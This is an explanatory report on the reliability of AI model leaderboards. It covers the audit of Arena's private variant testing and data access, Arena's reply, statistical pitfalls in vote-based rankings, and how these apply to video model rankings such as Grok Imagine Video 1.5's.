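Testing many variants can raise the published score because some variants are better and some get lucky votes. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about ±21, so the difference was 17 ± 30 points, which chance could easily explain. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That difference was 38 ± 34 points, so chance alone is a less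 likely explanation.

The researchers also simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of the results, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

The researchers also found that some companies get much more data from Arena than others. Developers who run their own models receive all the prompts Arena sends to those models, and popular models are sent more. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 22% for an xAI model and 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company.

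To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had an AI model judge the responses.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
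|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve, so the extra data apparently taught the model to answer the kind of prompt found on Arena. Users also repeat prompts, so old ones help predict new ones. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Finally, the researchers found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores of the models that remain. In a simulation with four models, the kind of prompt changed halfway through, and removing one model before that point changed the final ranking of the four.

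### Arena's reply and the rules since

Arena replied that testing many variants gives a much smaller benefit, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the benefit disappears as new votes come in. In a separate note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differ.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 independent votes against equally strong opponents, a score is typically off by about 6 points (its standard error). The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

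The two sides disagree more deeply about variants that really differ. Arena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company with 27 attempts will beat an equally good company with one. Both points are sound. The published score may correctly describe the chosen variant, but it exaggerates the developer's general lead, and choosing by score favours variants that please Arena's voters.

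Parts of the dispute are mostly about definitions. Arena said open models had 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% that an early version of the paper implied. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights published, for a total of 38.6%. Arena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so a gain there doesn't establish an equal gain on the real leaderboard. That is correct, although the ranking on ArenaHard usually matches Arena's closely.

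Arena denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. It pointed to a March 2024 policy by the research group then running the site, which described "preview testing" with developers (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena promised that a future version would state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the earlier version hadn't made this clear.

The audit ended with five main recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's current rules.

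| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results for unreleased models to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a model. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | The only limit is Arena's own capacity. |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | The rules contain no such quota. |
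| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Each public model usually has an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. |
| List all removed models | Arena keeps a public list. |

The preliminary label also resulted from this dispute. Arena first planned to use it only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted includes neither number.

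### Which findings could apply to video

Arena's rules on private testing also cover video models, so a video developer can choose the best of several variants. It is unknown how many variants of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 xAI tested. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models that year, two to three times as many as for "labs like xAI/OpenAI". That would be roughly three to five models per lab, mostly or entirely language and vision models.

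Suppose xAI had tested four equally good video variants and published only the one that scored highest. With a margin of error of ±11 points, which is plausible for the model's first score on 31 May, this would have added about 6 points on average, as much as the model's lead over Seedance 2.0 that day. By 23 June, the early votes made up only about an eighth of the total, so less than 1 of those points would have remained. By the autumn, they made up 4%. Selection could therefore have contributed to the model's early first place, but it has almost no effect on its rank at the end of the year.

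No one has tested whether developers gain from training on Arena's video votes. They could, since votes show which clips people like and Arena shares data with developers whose unreleased models it tests. But the experiment tested a small language model on text prompts, and repeated prompts may be rarer in image-to-video, where users upload their own pictures.

The finding about removed models is statistical, so it should apply to any leaderboard where prompts change over time. A video model that Arena no longer shows to voters keeps a score based on older prompts, while the scores of active models keep changing. The simulation doesn't measure the size of this effect on the video boards.

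The audit didn't examine Artificial Analysis or Design Arena. Artificial Analysis faces a different risk because it generates clips by running a fixed set of prompts through the developers' own services. A developer could in principle record the prompts and prepare a model for them. Artificial Analysis limits the benefit by replacing prompts regularly, and there is no evidence that xAI or anyone else has prepared a model this way.

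Singh and colleagues also mention studies in which people worked out which language model had written an answer and then voted for their favourite, though they didn't investigate this themselves. Voters might recognise a video model by its watermark or style, and Grok has enthusiastic supporters, but no such manipulation of the video boards is known.

### Votes that aren't independent

Confidence intervals are too narrow if votes by the same person tend to agree, for example because that person always prefers bright colours or fast movement.

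Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between votes by the same person. If a model has 5,500 votes, 20 from each voter, and the correlation is only 0.05, the divisor is 1.95 and the votes carry as much information as about 2,800 independent ones. A margin of ±11 points should then widen to about ±15.

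The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty, which more votes don't reduce. Artificial Analysis uses 500 prompts on its silent board. Suppose two models are equal on average, but one wins 80% of the time on half of all possible prompts and 20% on the other half. A set of 500 could easily include a few more prompts that suit one model. The choice of prompts alone would then add an uncertainty of about ±18 points to the difference between the models. A 10-point lead on such a board is therefore weak evidence that a model would also lead on other prompts.

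Some votes are also mistakes. *GenAI Arena*, by Jiang, Ku and colleagues, describes an early voting site for AI images and video that they ran in 2024. It reviews 303 of the site's votes and rates 76% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 7% wrong. If 7% of votes go to the wrong model at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58.6%, which shrinks a 70-point lead to 60 points. Random mistakes therefore make models look closer together but don't favour any of them.

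### When one number isn't enough

If each model has one strength score, and A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Real preferences don't have to follow this pattern. In the invented example below, three equally large groups of viewers care about different things.

| What the viewers care about most | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
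| Picture | A | B | C |
| Movement | B | C | A |
| Sound | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each model beats one rival with 67% of the votes and loses to the other. If voters compare all pairs equally often, the three models get the same score, and the formula predicts 50% for every pair.

The result is worse if the site never compares some pairs. Suppose it compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A then leads B by 120 points, and B leads C by 120. The 240-point gap between A and C implies that voters would choose A over C 80% of the time, but they would actually do so only 33% of the time.

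Video models have different strengths. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), written by the model's developers, compared its Pro version with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. For image-to-video, people preferred Seedance for overall visual quality, likeness to the starting image and following the prompt, but clearly preferred Kandinsky for speech. Which model wins overall depends on how much a voter cares about speech. In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's own tests of how well models follow prompts also had different leaders in different categories. For example, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro led on abstract challenges, and Google's Veo 3.1 led on making animals and objects move like people.

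Such differences make cycles possible but don't prove that they occur. On the site run by Jiang and colleagues, the top image model beat one rival 58% of the time, while the two models' scores implied 64%. With about 50 votes per pair, that gap could easily be chance. A board with millions of votes, such as Arena's, could test for cycles properly by comparing each pair's predicted and actual results.

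### Why first place tends to flatter

Some of a new leader's margin is usually luck, and this was probably true of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on 31 May. It led Seedance 2.0 by 6 points, which is also the average gap we would expect between two equally good models, given the likely uncertainty in both scores.

Luck inflates the top score more when there are more models. If five equally strong models each have a margin of ±10 points, the one in first place will be listed on average about 6 points above its true strength. With ten models, it will be listed about 8 points above. The 52-point lead over the previous Grok model is much too large to be explained by luck of this kind.

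### Expert and automated tests of video models

No published expert or automated test appears to cover Grok Imagine Video 1.5. Several 2026 studies tested the previous Grok model, and their results give some idea of how well votes agree with other kinds of judgement.

*RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used three AI models as judges to rank 20 video models. Each judge saw eight still frames from each of two clips and a list of detailed requirements for the task, and chose the better clip. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and inconsistent answers counted for less. The clips had no sound.

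The previous Grok model came second in text-to-video, behind Seedance 2.0, and third when the models had to continue from a starting image, behind Seedance 2.0 and PixVerse C1. This fits its results on Artificial Analysis, where it ranked much higher without sound than with sound.

The researchers then compared their rankings with those of five experts and the two voting sites. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

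| Ranking compared with the AI judges' ranking | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts, on a sample of 50 tasks | 0.87 | 0.90 from a starting image, 0.82 from a first and last frame |
| Artificial Analysis | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Arena | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The agreement is strong, but weakest for Arena's image-to-video board, where Grok Imagine Video 1.5 came first. One reason could be that Arena's users bring their own pictures and prompts, while half of the study's image-to-video tasks include both a first and a last frame. Many of the study's image-to-video tasks also show unusual physical processes, such as a hydraulic press crushing an object.

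The choice of tasks may also have helped ByteDance's Seedance models. The researchers kept only tasks on which Seedance 2.0 Fast did reasonably well and a weaker model, LTX 2.3 Fast, did badly. This would have excluded tasks that Grok could do but Seedance could not.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested six image-to-video models without relying on people's opinions. It gave each model the starting frame of a real experiment, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, and compared the generated clip with a recording of the experiment. The score measures where, when and how strongly things move, and how closely the images match the recording.

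The previous Grok model and Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 took the top two places, while Sora 2 was fifth. But an objective measurement can be as sensitive to its prompts as a vote. Wan 2.2 came first in an older version of the test, then fell to third after the researchers clarified the prompts and removed irrelevant movement from the recordings. Those revisions changed the order of 4 of the 15 possible pairs of models.

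Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A voting site would combine both periods into one score.

Human and automated ratings of the same clips can also differ. In *V2V-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models change an existing video, Grok was rated above Veo 3.1 and Open-Sora 2 by both methods for staying faithful to the original. People often preferred Veo for beauty, smooth movement and picture quality, while Grok had better automated scores on several measures. The study doesn't specify which Grok version it used.

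Other tests reward things that ordinary voters may overlook. Unlike Arena's voters, judges in *WorldReasonBench* (2026) have instructions to put a correct continuation of the scene ahead of an attractive picture, so a plain but plausible clip should usually beat a prettier one that makes no sense.

xAI claims that weight and momentum are more believable in version 1.5, but this claim still lacks an independent physical test. Studies published since the release don't provide one. *H2R-Bench* (August 2026), a study of videos that replace human hands with robot hands, lists "Grok Imagine Video" without a version number. *Sci-VBench* (August 2026), a test of scientific knowledge, includes Gemini Omni Flash and HappyHorse-1.1, both new at the time, but no Grok model.

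### Commercial ties

Arena began as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. It is now a company. Arena says in its FAQ that it earns money by selling evaluations to "enterprises, model labs, and developers", so some of the companies it ranks can also be its customers. Whether xAI is a customer is not public.

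Arena wrote about its independence in 2025, saying, "We stand by the integrity and transparency of the Chatbot Arena platform." It described its mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation" and said that every developer may test as many models as its capacity allows. Outsiders can check part of this because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, but they can't check the private tests, which are the part most useful to paying developers.

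Artificial Analysis says that "ongoing work with leading model labs" helped it choose the capabilities it tests. Through this work it learns what the labs are trying to improve, but the work could also bias the test towards their priorities. The company's statement on fairness covers only model versions, and in it the company reserves the right to label altered versions and limit how many variants of one model it lists, "to preserve the fairness of our default benchmarks". It also hides the models' names from its screened evaluators, so a commercial relationship couldn't easily influence individual votes.

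Design Arena offers leaderboard data through its API, and AI developers are obvious customers for it. Its published safeguards, such as random selection and hidden names, protect against favouritism in a single comparison, but they don't cover decisions such as when to add or remove a model.

There is no evidence that any of the three sites changed a ranking for money. The audit of Arena found unequal access to testing and data, which can help large developers without anyone paying for a better score.
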